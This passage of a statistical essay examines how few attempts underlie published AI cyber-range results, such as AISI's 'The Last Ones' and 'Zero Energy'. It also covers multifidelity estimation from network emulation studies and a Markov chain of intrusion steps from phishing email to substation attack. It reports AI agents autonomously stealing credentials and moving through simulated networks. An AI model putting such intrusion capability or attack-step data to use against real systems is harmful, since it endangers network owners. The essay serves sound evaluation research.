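R = √( (W/B) × (S/C) )

With W/B of one half and a new setting that costs 50 times as much as a run, R is 5.

### Ten attempts at "The Last Ones"

Each attempt by an AI agent is scored one for success or zero for failure. If the agent's true success rate is p, the within-setting variance is p(1 − p), or 0.21 for a rate of 30 percent. The variation comes largely from the agent itself, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, and one different command early on can change what it does next.

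The best-known public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 hosts in four subnets. The agent starts without credentials. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it has to find vulnerabilities, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI divides the route into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and its designers deliberately included a route to the goal.

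In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution of the range. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished in none of its 10 attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's count as 2 of 10, but in May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave it as 3 of 10 without explaining the change. The same post reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and that it also finished "Cooling Tower", AISI's range for industrial control systems, in 3 of 10.

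By the summer, several models had solved "The Last Ones". AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Four publicly released closed models had also solved it, and the two most capable did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

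AISI then moved on to a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates a company that does sensitive research. The company's machines run endpoint protection, and the range has no deliberately planted route. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An infrastructure problem cut a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run short.

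### What ten attempts can show

Over ten runs, an agent with a true success rate of 30 percent has about a 27 percent chance of succeeding exactly three times, a 3 percent chance of failing every time, and a 5 percent chance of succeeding six times or more. The observed success rate can therefore be far from the true one, and a confidence interval gives the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count.

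The exact method, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, finds the two limits separately. For 3 successes in 10, the lower limit is the rate at which three or more successes would have only a 2.5 percent chance. That rate is 6.7 percent. The upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer successes would have only a 2.5 percent chance, which is 65 percent. The same calculation for the other counts gives these intervals:

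| Model and range | Successes | 95 percent interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 percent |
| GPT-5.5, "The Last Ones", earlier count | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56 percent |
| GPT-5.5, "The Last Ones", later count | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 percent |
| Newer Mythos Preview, "The Last Ones" | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 percent |
| Newer Mythos Preview, "Cooling Tower" | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 percent |
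| Kimi K3, "The Last Ones" | 1 of 10 | 0.3 to 45 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, "Zero Energy" | 12 of 12 | 74 to 100 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra, "Zero Energy" | 11 of 11 | 72 to 100 percent |

The exact interval is somewhat wider than necessary because it guarantees at least 95 percent coverage whatever the true rate. Wilson's method, a common alternative, gives 11 to 60 percent for 3 successes in 10. The textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors works badly with so few attempts. For 12 successes in 12, it gives 100 to 100 percent. Bootstrapping the 12 results (redrawing them at random with repeats allowed) gives the same interval because there are no failures to draw.

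A success count of zero also needs an interval. If an agent fails in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, the rate at which ten straight failures would have a 5 percent chance. After five failures in five attempts, the limit is 45 percent. This matters for claims that a model cannot do something, because some published results come from five runs. For example, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses five-run data from "The Last Ones".

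The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the older one in 3 of 10, and AISI called the newer one's results stronger. If the two were equally capable, their nine successes would be split at least this unevenly 37 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37), so the counts alone are poor evidence of an improvement. AISI had other evidence, including the newer checkpoint's success on "Cooling Tower", which the older one could not finish.

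Even the difference between no solutions and the first few can be statistically unclear. Comparing Opus 4.6's 0 of 10 with Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 gives a p-value of 0.21. Comparing Kimi K3's single success with the strongest closed model's 7 of 10 gives 0.02, while comparing it with 6 of 10 gives 0.06. On "Zero Energy", the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is so wide that three failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol would have been enough for a p-value of 0.002.

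Ten attempts per model are too few to detect the differences testers usually care about. If one model's true success rate is 30 percent and another's is 60 percent, Fisher's test on ten attempts each detects the difference only about one time in eight. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the usual formula gives about 40 attempts each, and Fisher's test, which is more conservative, needs closer to 50. Estimating a single rate near 30 percent to within 10 points either way takes about 80 attempts, and to within 5 points takes about 320. Counting the steps completed in each attempt can reveal a difference with fewer attempts than counting only full completions, and runs of a cheaper model may narrow the interval.

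### One range or many

These intervals estimate only how often the agent would succeed if it attacked the same range repeatedly. Readers often want to know its success rate on networks in general. To estimate that, the two-level formula applies with ranges in place of settings, so M is the number of ranges and R is the number of attempts on each.

Suppose an agent's success rate averages 0.3 over all the networks of interest, and the rates for individual networks have a standard deviation of 0.25. B is then 0.0625. W, the average of p(1 − p) over the networks, is 0.3 − 0.3² − 0.0625 = 0.1475. Dividing ten attempts in different ways gives quite different errors:

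| Design | Standard error for networks in general |
|---|---|
| 10 attempts on 1 range | 0.28 |
| 5 attempts on each of 2 ranges | 0.21 |
| 2 attempts on each of 5 ranges | 0.17 |
| 1 attempt on each of 10 ranges | 0.14 |

With 100 attempts on one range, the standard error would still be 0.25. Ten attempts on a single range provide less evidence about networks in general than three attempts on three different ranges would.

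The value of 0.25 is an assumption, and the published results don't provide a measurement to replace it. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on one range and 3 of 10 on the other, which could be due to chance or a real difference in difficulty. Even if the difference is real, two ranges are too few to estimate a standard deviation. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves cyber ranges out of its trend estimates because AISI had only two at the time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* likewise treats comparisons on its ranges as weaker evidence than its larger set of short tasks.

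The formula also assumes that the ranges are a random sample of the networks of interest. AISI's ranges are not, because specialists built each one to test particular skills. Adding ten more ranges without defenders will reduce the standard error for undefended networks but will not measure the success rate on defended ones.

Repeats don't expose a fault that is present in every run either. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that a misconfigured router on "Zero Energy" let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI disclosed the error and plans separate tests from outside and inside the network. All 23 completed runs by the two Astra models had this access, so the intervals of 74 to 100 and 72 to 100 percent apply to an attacker who can already reach those services. The rate for an attacker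 who starts outside could be much lower.

### Statistical guidance and what evaluators publish

In 2024, Evan Miller of the AI company Anthropic published *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper on statistics for tests in which a model answers many questions. He treats the questions as a sample from a larger population and recommends reporting a standard error with every score. When questions come in related groups, such as several about the same passage, he recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for their similarity and can be more than three times as large as the simple one. He also splits the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's random answers. Repeating each question reduces only the second part, just as repeating an emulation at one setting reduces only the variance from randomness between runs.

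Two of Miller's other recommendations also work well for cyber ranges. He recommends comparing models on the same questions and analyzing the differences, so that a hard question counts against both. Testers can do this by running both agents on every range. He also recommends calculating before the test how many questions are needed to detect a difference of a given size. However, his standard error formulas suit tests with hundreds of questions, so an exact interval is safer for ten attempts on one range.

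AISI's method varies with the kind of test. For its time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, it uses a hierarchical bootstrap. This redraws the tasks at random, redraws the runs within each task, and recalculates the time horizon, 1,000 times in all. The spread of the results therefore includes variance both between tasks and between runs of the same task. The latest models succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, so their intervals extended very far upward.

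For the cyber ranges, AISI publishes counts of complete solutions and a graph of the average number of steps completed. The graph's shaded band shows the lowest and highest results at each token budget. Unlike a confidence interval, this band tends to widen with more runs. For normally distributed results, the gap between lowest and highest averages about 2.3 standard deviations with 5 runs and about 3.5 with 15. In its post on Mythos Preview, AISI notes that three of the models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only 5 beyond that. Their bands would tend to narrow at that point even if the models became no more consistent.

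In their assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI put 95 percent confidence intervals on the results of a benchmark of 41 software vulnerabilities, but not on the counts out of 10 for "The Last Ones". CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, has a graph with error bars of one standard error. These bars are about half as long as 95 percent intervals, so a reader who compares the two documents by eye may think the GLM-5.2 result is more precise than it is.

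Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate of whichever agent software did best. That makes sense for testers who want to know what a model can do with good tools, but the highest of several noisy rates is likely to be higher than that program's true rate. If four agent programs all have a true rate of 30 percent and each gets ten attempts, the highest measured rate will average about 45 percent. The bias is smaller when each rate rests on more attempts. Testers can remove the bias by choosing the best program on one set of attempts and measuring it on a fresh set.

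### The cost of more attempts

Token prices are seldom a good reason not to repeat an attempt 40 or 50 times. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on its ranges at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Forty runs with Opus 4.6 would cost about $3,400. Help Net Security gives median costs on "Zero Energy" of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so 40 runs would cost roughly $7,000 and $17,000 respectively. These figures leave out servers and staff, but they are small sums for a government institute deciding how dangerous a model is.

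Time is a better objection to repeating runs. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so 40 runs one after another would take about 71 days. Testers who get access to a model shortly before its release may not have that long. Running ten copies of the range at once would cut this to about a week, if the copies don't slow one another down and the model's provider allows that much traffic.

The range itself is probably the largest cost, since experts have to design and check it, and this affects how many attempts each range should get. Suppose a new range costs $50,000 and an attempt costs $100. With the values of W and B from the ten-attempt example, the best number of attempts per range is √((0.1475/0.0625) × 500), or about 34, so ten would be too few. If testers can produce a variant of an existing range for $1,000 by changing its layout, software and passwords, the best number is about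 five attempts per variant. Variants of one range resemble one another more than unrelated networks do, so they don't fully replace new ranges.

Testers can also save attempts by fixing a staged rule beforehand, such as running ten attempts, stopping if all fail or all succeed, and otherwise continuing to 40. Stopping whenever the result looks good biases the estimate. If testers stop at an agent's first success and report one success in however many attempts it took, an agent with a true success rate of 30 percent will appear to succeed 52 percent of the time on average. Stopping at the first success is reasonable for testers who only want to know whether the agent can succeed at all, or who are considering an attacker who can keep trying. They should then report that the agent succeeded on, say, its third attempt, rather than a success rate of 33 percent.

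## Combining a few emulated runs with many runs of a cheap model

In SECURE's command-and-control study, ten emulated runs at one combination of settings took 27 minutes, while the team's formulas for the same events took about a hundredth of a second. In multifidelity estimation, the analyst emulates a few dozen settings and runs a fast model like these formulas at many thousands, to check whether the few dozen happened to be unusual. The theory is older than SECURE, but Pinar and colleagues say in the handbook that, to their knowledge, they were the first to demonstrate it on emulated cyber experiments.

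### The detector as a filter

In the final report, Pinar and colleagues compare Snort to a filter in a water supply. Water carrying both harmless matter and toxins collects in a tank and passes through the filter. If water arrives faster than the filter can handle, a bypass valve opens and the excess flows on unfiltered. The packets are the water and Snort's memory is the tank.

The formulas divide time into steps and treat traffic as a Poisson process, in which packets arrive independently at a fixed average rate. The analyst enters the rates of harmless and malicious packets, their average size, the detector's capacity, and the chance that each kind of packet triggers an alert. The formulas then give the expected number of true and false alerts at each moment and the probability of at least a given number of each.

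The calculation is short when Snort keeps up with the traffic. In the command-and-control stress test, about four packets a second carried the malware's signature. If Snort catches 95 percent of them, it raises an average of 3.8 alerts a second, and the probability of at least three alerts in the first second is

1 − e^(−3.8) × (1 + 3.8 + 3.8²/2) = 0.73

At 200 bytes a packet, that traffic comes to 204,000 bytes a second. If Snort could process only 100,000 bytes a second, about half of the packets would bypass it and the average would fall to about 1.9 alerts a second. Under more extreme loads, Snort may stop raising alerts until its memory clears.

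The team calibrated the formulas on a first set of emulated runs and tested them on further runs. The expected number of alerts generally fell within the 95 percent confidence interval for the emulator's average, both with and without overload. In the team's published example of the KS test, the p-value was about 0.2 at the ninth time step and never fell below 0.1, so the test showed no clear difference. Pinar and colleagues say the two models were similar but not identical at the many other settings they compared, but they give no figures for those comparisons.

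### The scan as a series of states

The second model tracks an Nmap scan using three lists of hosts: those not yet scanned, those being probed, and those finished. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next group of hosts, and then the probability that each probe gets an answer or times out. It repeats any probes that time out and continues until every host is finished. The result is a tree of possible scans with a probability for each branch.

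For example, the slow scan probes four hosts at a time, and four of the 24 hosts are open. If Nmap picks the hosts in random order, the first group has a 46 percent chance (4,845/10,626) of containing no open host and a 43 percent chance of containing exactly one. To find out when Snort would raise an alert, the team applied its rule of five resets in 60 seconds to the model's results.

The model's average number of open ports found at each moment lay inside the 95 percent confidence interval for the average of 1,000 emulated runs. This is a fairly demanding check of the average, because if the count varies by about one port from run to run, the interval extends only about 0.06 ports either way.

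Pinar and colleagues claim a speed advantage only for small networks, because the number of states grows quickly with the number of hosts. With 24 hosts, there are 5 × 9 × 13 = 585 possible mixtures of open, closed and filtered hosts still to scan. With 240 hosts in the same proportions, there are more than 400,000.

The team used the command-and-control formulas for its multifidelity study. The method needs a fast model whose results rise and fall with the emulator's as the settings change, but the two models' results don't have to match. Formulas that always gave half the emulator's number of alerts would fail a KS test, given enough runs, but would still work perfectly here.

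### Correcting a small sample with a large one

Suppose the analyst emulates N settings drawn at random and runs the cheap model at the same N settings. The analyst then runs the cheap model at many more settings, for a total of r × N. The multifidelity estimate is

estimate = H + α × (L₁ − L₂)

H is the emulator's average over the N settings, L₁ is the cheap model's average over the same N settings, and L₂ is the cheap model's average over all r × N settings. The analyst chooses the weight α.

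Suppose the emulator averages 4.0 alerts over 40 settings, and the formulas average 4.4 over the same 40 settings but 4.1 over 80,000. The 40 settings evidently had somewhat more traffic than usual, so the emulator's average is probably too high as well. With a weight of −1, the estimate is 4.0 − (4.4 − 4.1) = 3.7.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average for whatever the emulator measures, because L₁ and L₂ have the same expected value, so their difference averages to zero. This holds for any fixed weight, even if the formulas are badly wrong. If they always counted two alerts too many, L₁ and L₂ would both rise by two and their difference would stay the same.

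The weight does affect the variance of the estimate, which is

(1/N) × [ σ_H² + ((r − 1)/r) × (α²σ_L² + 2αρσ_Hσ_L) ]

Here σ_H and σ_L are the spreads of the two models' results across settings, and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is lowest when

α = −ρ × σ_H/σ_L

and putting this weight into the formula gives

(σ_H²/N) × (1 − ρ² × (r − 1)/r)

The first factor is the variance from the emulated runs alone. The second, the variance factor, is the share of that variance that remains after the correction. If r is very large, the variance factor is close to 1 − ρ².

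Pinar and colleagues use the same formula with the same plus sign, but write that the weight approaches 1 at later times, when the two models match best. With that formula, the weight has to approach −1. *Exploration of Multifidelity Approaches for Uncertainty Quantification in Network Applications* (Geraci, Swiler and colleagues, 2019) gives the best weight with a minus sign. An analyst who used +1 would push the estimate in the wrong direction and roughly quadruple its variance. The team could not have achieved its published variance reductions that way, so the error is probably in the write-up, not the calculation.

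The technique is also called approximate control variates. The 2025 paper *Control variates for variance-reduced ratio of means estimators* treats the two as the same method. A control variate is a quantity that correlates with the one of interest and has a known average. The method is approximate because the analyst has to estimate the cheap model's average from extra runs.

### What the formulas added to 18 hours of emulation

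After 18 hours of emulation, the team had results for 40 settings and had to choose r, since running the cheap model at more settings reduces the variance but takes time. The most efficient value is

r = √( (C_H/C_L) × ρ²/(1 − ρ²) )

where C_H and C_L are the costs of one setting on the emulator and on the cheap model. An emulated setting took 1,620 seconds and a calculated one 0.01 seconds, so the cost ratio was 162,000. For alerts by second 10, the best r was 2,171, or 86,840 settings in total. The formulas needed about 14 minutes for these, which is 0.53 of one emulated setting.

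The value r = 2,171 implies a squared correlation of about 0.97, so the variance factor is about 0.034. To reach the same precision with the emulator alone, the team would have needed roughly 1,200 settings, or 22 days of emulation.

Pinar and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the alert counts was nearly 92 percent of their average. With 40 settings, the standard error is about 15 percent of the average, and a 99.7 percent interval extends 44 percent either way. Using the formulas as well narrows the interval to about 8 percent either way.

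The gain is much smaller for alerts by second 1, because few alerts have occurred by then and chance affects the count more. Even perfect formulas for the expected count would not correlate perfectly with an average of ten emulated runs, because some run-to-run variability remains in the average.

In the previous section's rough model of this study, the number of alerts by second 10 had a between-setting variance of 8 and a within-setting variance of 4. Perfect formulas would remove the between-setting variance, leaving the estimated mean with a variance of 4/400, or a standard error of 0.1 alerts instead of 0.46. The standard error would be the same whether the team spread the 400 runs over 40 settings or 400. With imperfect formulas, more settings would still be better.

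The correlation is estimated from only 40 settings. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the 95 percent interval for the variance factor at second 10 is about 0.02 to 0.06, so the gain is large throughout that range. With only five or ten paired runs, a badly estimated weight could make the estimate worse. Pham and Gorodetsky (2022), in *Ensemble approximate control variate estimators*, account for uncertainty in the weights and derive the minimum number of samples that guarantees a reduction in variance.

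### When the cheap model is noisy too

The command-and-control formulas give an exact expected value, but a network simulator, like an emulator, gives a different result on each run. To study this case, the team drew random alert counts from the formulas, at 0.001 seconds each, instead of using the expected value. The analyst must then also choose how many draws to average at each setting. Averaging too few leaves noise that lowers the correlation with the emulated results, while averaging too many wastes time.

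Geraci, Swiler and Debusschere (2021), in *MultiFidelity UQ sampling for Stochastic Simulations*, calculated the number of draws that gives the most precision for the computing time. It was between 100 and 300, depending on the time of interest. The team used 274, the best number for second 1. The table compares this choice with others. Computing time is measured in emulated settings, and the variance factors are relative to 40 emulated settings alone.

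| Emulated settings | Total settings for the cheap model | Draws per setting | Total cost | Factor at 1 s | Factor at 5 s | Factor at 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 70,500 | 10 | 41 | 0.425 | 0.091 | 0.050 |
| 40 | about 461,500 | 10 | 43 | 0.424 | 0.090 | 0.049 |
| 40 | about 16,800 | 274 | 43 | 0.297 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| 43 | none | none | 43 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The method removed between 70 and 97 percent of the variance with 274 draws, and between 58 and 95 percent with ten. Running more than six times as many settings, still with ten draws each, made almost no difference because noise in each ten-draw average was already limiting the correlation. Using the same computing time to emulate three more settings would have removed only 7 percent of the variance.

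An analyst with exact formulas doesn't need this step, because one 0.01-second calculation replaces 274 draws that take 0.27 seconds. The step matters for models that take little compute but have to be run repeatedly, including most of the candidates for AI tests.

### Simpler network problems

Before the command-and-control study, Geraci and colleagues tried the method on a network with one client and one server. In one test, both models were ns-3 simulations. In the slow one, the client requested a 16-megabyte page 100 times, and a run took 20 minutes. In the fastest one, the client requested a 500-byte page ten times, and a run took 0.15 seconds.

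In the other test, the team wanted the average number of requests completed per second, with the link speed varying from 5 to 500 megabits a second and the page size from 500 bytes to 16 megabytes. They ran the version that needed the most computation in minimega, with 100 requests averaged over ten repetitions, and two versions that needed less in ns-3.

| Cheap model | Cost relative to the emulation | Correlation with the emulation | Variance for the same budget, relative to emulation alone |
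|---|---|---|---|
| ns-3 with 10 requests | 0.016 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| ns-3 with 1 request | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

The simulation that took less computing also had the higher correlation, so the more detailed one was not worth the extra computing. Swiler and colleagues describe the better result as a fourfold reduction in variance for the same amount of computing.

For the better model, Geraci and colleagues list a ratio r of 10.8 simulated settings per emulated one, or 5,415 for 500 emulations. Their formula for r gives about 46, and swapping ρ² and 1 − ρ² in it produces the smaller figure. With r = 10.8, the variance factor would be about 0.26 before counting the simulations' computing time. Anyone who reuses the example should recalculate r.

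*Exploration of multifidelity UQ sampling strategies for computer network applications* (Geraci, Crussell and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the same group, reports that the method beat plain Monte Carlo sampling on every network problem they tried. All of these studies estimated averages. In 2019, Geraci's team listed rare outcomes, discrete variables and more complex networks as future work.

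### A narrow interval around the wrong number

Geraci and colleagues explicitly treat the emulator as unbiased and aim only to reduce the variance. An emulator can still be wrong because of an overloaded host or a missing defender, and the cheap model can't correct that error.

A narrower interval can make such an error more misleading. If the emulator's average were 10 percent too high, the wide interval from 40 emulated settings (44 percent either way) would still contain the true value about 99 percent of the time. The multifidelity interval (8 percent either way) would contain it less than a quarter of the time, although both are nominally 99.7 percent confidence intervals.

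The method can correct the emulator's error if the emulator serves as the cheap model and physical equipment as the expensive one. Robot developers have a similar problem because real tests are slow and simulated ones are fast. *Leveraging Correlation Across Test Platforms for Variance-Reduced Metric Estimation* (2025) describes a method that pairs real tests with simulations of the same tests, then adds many more simulated ones. Its confidence intervals are tighter than those from the real tests alone, as long as the simulation predicts real performance. The estimate applies to the real robot because H comes from the real tests. A cyber team would need to run physical tests in a reasonable number of different settings.

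The method also depends heavily on the correlation. The next table shows the maximum number of emulated settings, run without the cheap model, that 40 emulated settings can match when combined with unlimited runs of the cheap model.

| Squared correlation | Equivalent number of emulated settings |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 400 |
| 0.97 | about 1,300 |

Like the sensitivity results, the correlation depends on the input ranges. In the rough model of the command-and-control study, the between-setting variance at second 10 is 8, so the highest possible squared correlation is 8/(8 + 0.4), or 0.95. If the traffic settings varied less and that variance were 0.8, the limit would be 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67. An analyst who narrows the ranges therefore has to measure the correlation again.

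A yes-or-no outcome also lowers the correlation. Suppose two models' alert counts are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.98, and the analyst asks only whether each count is above its median. The squared correlation falls from 0.96 to 0.76, because settings with counts near the median often fall above it in one model and below it in the other.

Relying only on a model that takes little compute is risky, even when the model looks plausible. *SplitSim*, a 2024 paper on simulating large networks, compares NetCache and Pegasus, two systems that move some of a server's work into the network's switches. NetCache had 33 percent higher throughput in an ns-3 simulation, but Pegasus had 47 percent higher throughput in a detailed simulation of the whole system. The server's software was the bottleneck, and ns-3 did not model it. In a multifidelity study, the analyst would run both systems on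 the detailed simulator and use those runs to determine which had higher throughput.

### Cheap stand-ins for an AI attacker

Testers of AI agents could use this method to run fewer long attempts. The possible cheap models resemble a full attempt in different ways.

| Cheap stand-in | What it shares with a full attempt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller AI model on the same range | The difficulty of the network | Its chance successes and failures are its own |
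| A simulated network that imitates machines' replies | The layout and the agent | The full-size model still has to run, so the saving may be small |
| The first part of an attempt | The agent's early choices and luck | Early progress may not predict the outcome |
| An automated grader that reads the log | Everything that happened in the attempt | It needs completed attempts |

If there is only one range, even a thousand attempts by a smaller stand-in model would not narrow the interval for the larger model, because the two agents' attempts on that range are independent and therefore uncorrelated.

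With many ranges, the two agents' results can correlate because both will tend to fail on the hard networks, but the correlation is limited when each attempt gives only a yes or no. In the previous section's example, success rates averaged 0.3 across networks with a standard deviation of 0.25. Even a perfect measure of each network's difficulty would have a squared correlation of 0.0625/0.21, or 0.30, with the outcome of a single attempt. Forty attempts on 40 networks would then be at most as precise as 57 without the smaller model, and a real smaller model would do worse than the perfect measure. If it fails on every network, its results have no variance and the correlation is undefined.

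The cheap model also has to run on many more ranges than the full agent. In SECURE, the computer only had to draw new numbers to create a new setting, but a new cyber range is expensive. If the cheap model ran on 200 ranges and the full agent on 40 of them, the full agent's 40 attempts would be about as informative as 52 attempts without the cheap model. Testers who have 160 more ranges would learn more by running the full agent on some of them, unless its attempts cost far more than the ranges.

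The first part of an attempt is a better candidate, because it comes from the same run. Suppose testers let 40 attempts use the full token budget and stop another 80 after a tenth of it. Together these use as many tokens as 48 full attempts. If the squared correlation between early progress and final success is 0.5, the variance of the estimated success rate is 1 − 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.67, times what the 40 full attempts alone would give, so the estimate is as precise as one from 60 full attempts. If the squared correlation is 0.2, the estimate is only as precise as one from 46 full attempts, so using all the tokens on full attempts would be better. The agent should get the same information about its budget in both groups, or the groups will not be comparable.

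### Graders and prediction-powered inference

For some outcomes, judging an attempt costs more than running it. A program can check whether an agent reached a protected database, but an expert may have to read the log to decide whether the route was realistic. An AI model can read the same logs for less money, though less reliably.

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for this situation, combines a few trusted labels with many predictions, using the same algebra as multifidelity estimation. The expert's judgements replace the emulator's results, and the grader's judgements replace the formulas' results. The basic version fixes the weight at −1, and refined versions choose it from the data.

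Suppose a team has the logs of 1,000 attempts, and the grader counts 300 as realistic successes. Experts read 100 of the logs, chosen at random. Of these 100, the grader counts 32 as successes and the experts count 26, including 24 that the grader also counted.

- The experts' readings alone give a success rate of 26 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 17 to 35 percent.
- The grader alone gives 30 percent, which is probably too high, because it was more generous than the experts on the logs they both read.
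- The squared correlation between the two sets of judgements is 0.59 and the best weight is −0.72. The combined estimate is 26 − 0.72 × (32 − 30), or about 24.6 percent, with an interval of about 19 to 30 percent.

The experts' 100 readings now give an estimate about as precise as 210 would without the grader. The grader's overcounting does not bias the estimate, because the analyst uses only the difference between the grader's two averages. This holds only if the logs the experts read are chosen at random. If they read only the logs that the grader had marked as successes, they would never see the successes it had missed.

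A team can also combine several weak signals. The robot-testing method from 2025 includes a fitted function that turns the simulated results into a better predictor of the real ones, which helps when the original correlation is low. For an intrusion test, a similar function might combine the number of steps completed and alerts raised with the time to the first stolen password. The team should fit this function on one group of attempts and measure the correlation on another, because a flexible function can match 40 outcomes by chance.

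### Why rare successes are hard to predict

Low-fidelity models help least with the rarest successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 percent of attempts, and its early progress identifies a promising tenth of the attempts. A fifth of those succeed and none of the others do. Early progress then rules out 90 percent of attempts, but its squared correlation with success is only 0.18 because it doesn't distinguish the promising attempts that succeed from the larger number that fail. With this signal, 40 full attempts would estimate the success rate at most as precisely as 49 would without it.

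There is also a 45 percent chance that all 40 attempts fail. In that case, the testers can't estimate the correlation or the weight, and the formula adds nothing to the plain result of 0 in 40.

A better use of the signal is to decide which attempts to continue. This resembles importance sampling, in which the analyst draws more of the cases likely to produce a rare outcome, then weights the results to compensate. Pham and Gorodetsky also extend a multifidelity version of that technique.

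In this example, the testers could start 400 attempts, stop each after a tenth of its budget, and continue only the 40 or so promising ones. This would use the same total budget as 76 full attempts. The standard error of the success rate would be about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 76 full attempts.

This design assumes that the other 360 attempts would all have failed, so the testers should also continue a random sample of those. If they continue ten and one succeeds, that success represents 36, and the estimated rate rises from about 2 percent to about 11 percent. With a sample that small, the interval would be very wide, so the testers would need to continue many more before relying on the estimate.

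## Estimating the success of a whole intrusion from its steps

SECURE's emulated studies cover only two steps of the attack, but a power company needs to know how likely an intruder is to get from the first email to the point of switching off substations. To estimate this, the SECURE team joined the steps in a Markov chain, a model with a fixed set of states in which the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current one.

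### Nine states from an email to the substations

*Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) gives the chain's probabilities for one-hour time steps. In each hour, the attacker moves to the next state, stays in the same one, or returns to the start if the defender detects the attack.

| State | Falls back | Stays | Moves on | Chance of moving on before falling back |
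|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2. Email reaches an employee | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3. Employee follows the link | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 4. Malware runs | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5. Malware finds the engineering workstation's address | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 6. Malware reports to its server | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7. Malware moves to the workstation | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
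| 8. Scan finds field devices | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 9. Ready to strike | 0.05 | 0.95 | – | – |

The last column leaves out hours in which nothing happens, because they delay the outcome without changing it. For the scan, the value is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.50), or 0.39. Multiplying the values in the column gives 0.039, which agrees with the figure of about 4 percent that Outkin and colleagues report for an attack that succeeds undetected. An attacker who starts again after every failure would need about 25 attempts and 100 hours on average.

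Outkin and colleagues call these values rough approximations. The values come from expert judgement and published research, such as a finding that people open about 30 percent of phishing emails. For each step, they chose a distribution for how long the attacker needs, calculated the chance of finishing within the hour, and multiplied that by the chance that the defender detects nothing in that hour. The scan's figures imply a 0.64 chance of finishing, and 0.64 × (1 − 0.50) gives the 0.32 in the table.

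The length of the time step affects the result. With one-hour steps, a scan that finishes after ten minutes counts as a failure if the defender would have detected it after fifty minutes. If both times follow exponential distributions, shortening the steps to a few seconds would raise the scan's chance of success from 0.39 to 0.60, and the whole attack's from 4 percent to 6 percent.

A second version of the chain uses data from MITRE, which tested twelve security vendors' products against techniques used by the hacking group APT-3. Outkin and colleagues used the share of vendors that detected a step as the probability of detecting it. They did this for two variants of the attack and three defenders. The least skilled defender acts only on known signs of compromise, the next also acts on specific alerts, and the most skilled also acts on vague, general ones.

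Against the second variant, the least skilled defender lets the attacker through undetected about 80 percent of the time, the next about 10 percent, and the most skilled about 6 percent. The most skilled defender does worse against the first variant, letting the attacker through about 20 percent of the time. In this version, the employee always follows the link, because the attacker can fail only by being detected and the chain gives the defender no chance to detect anything before the malware runs. If that step had the first version's probability of 0.25, all of these figures would be a quarter as large.

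### Measured values for two of the states

Pinar and colleagues replaced the guesses for states 6 and 8 with values from their emulations and formulas.

| Step | Condition | Time step | Probability of detection | Probability of moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command and control | Snort keeps up with the traffic | 16 seconds | 0.565 | 0.435 |
| Command and control | Snort drops packets | 16 seconds | 0.372 | 0.628 |
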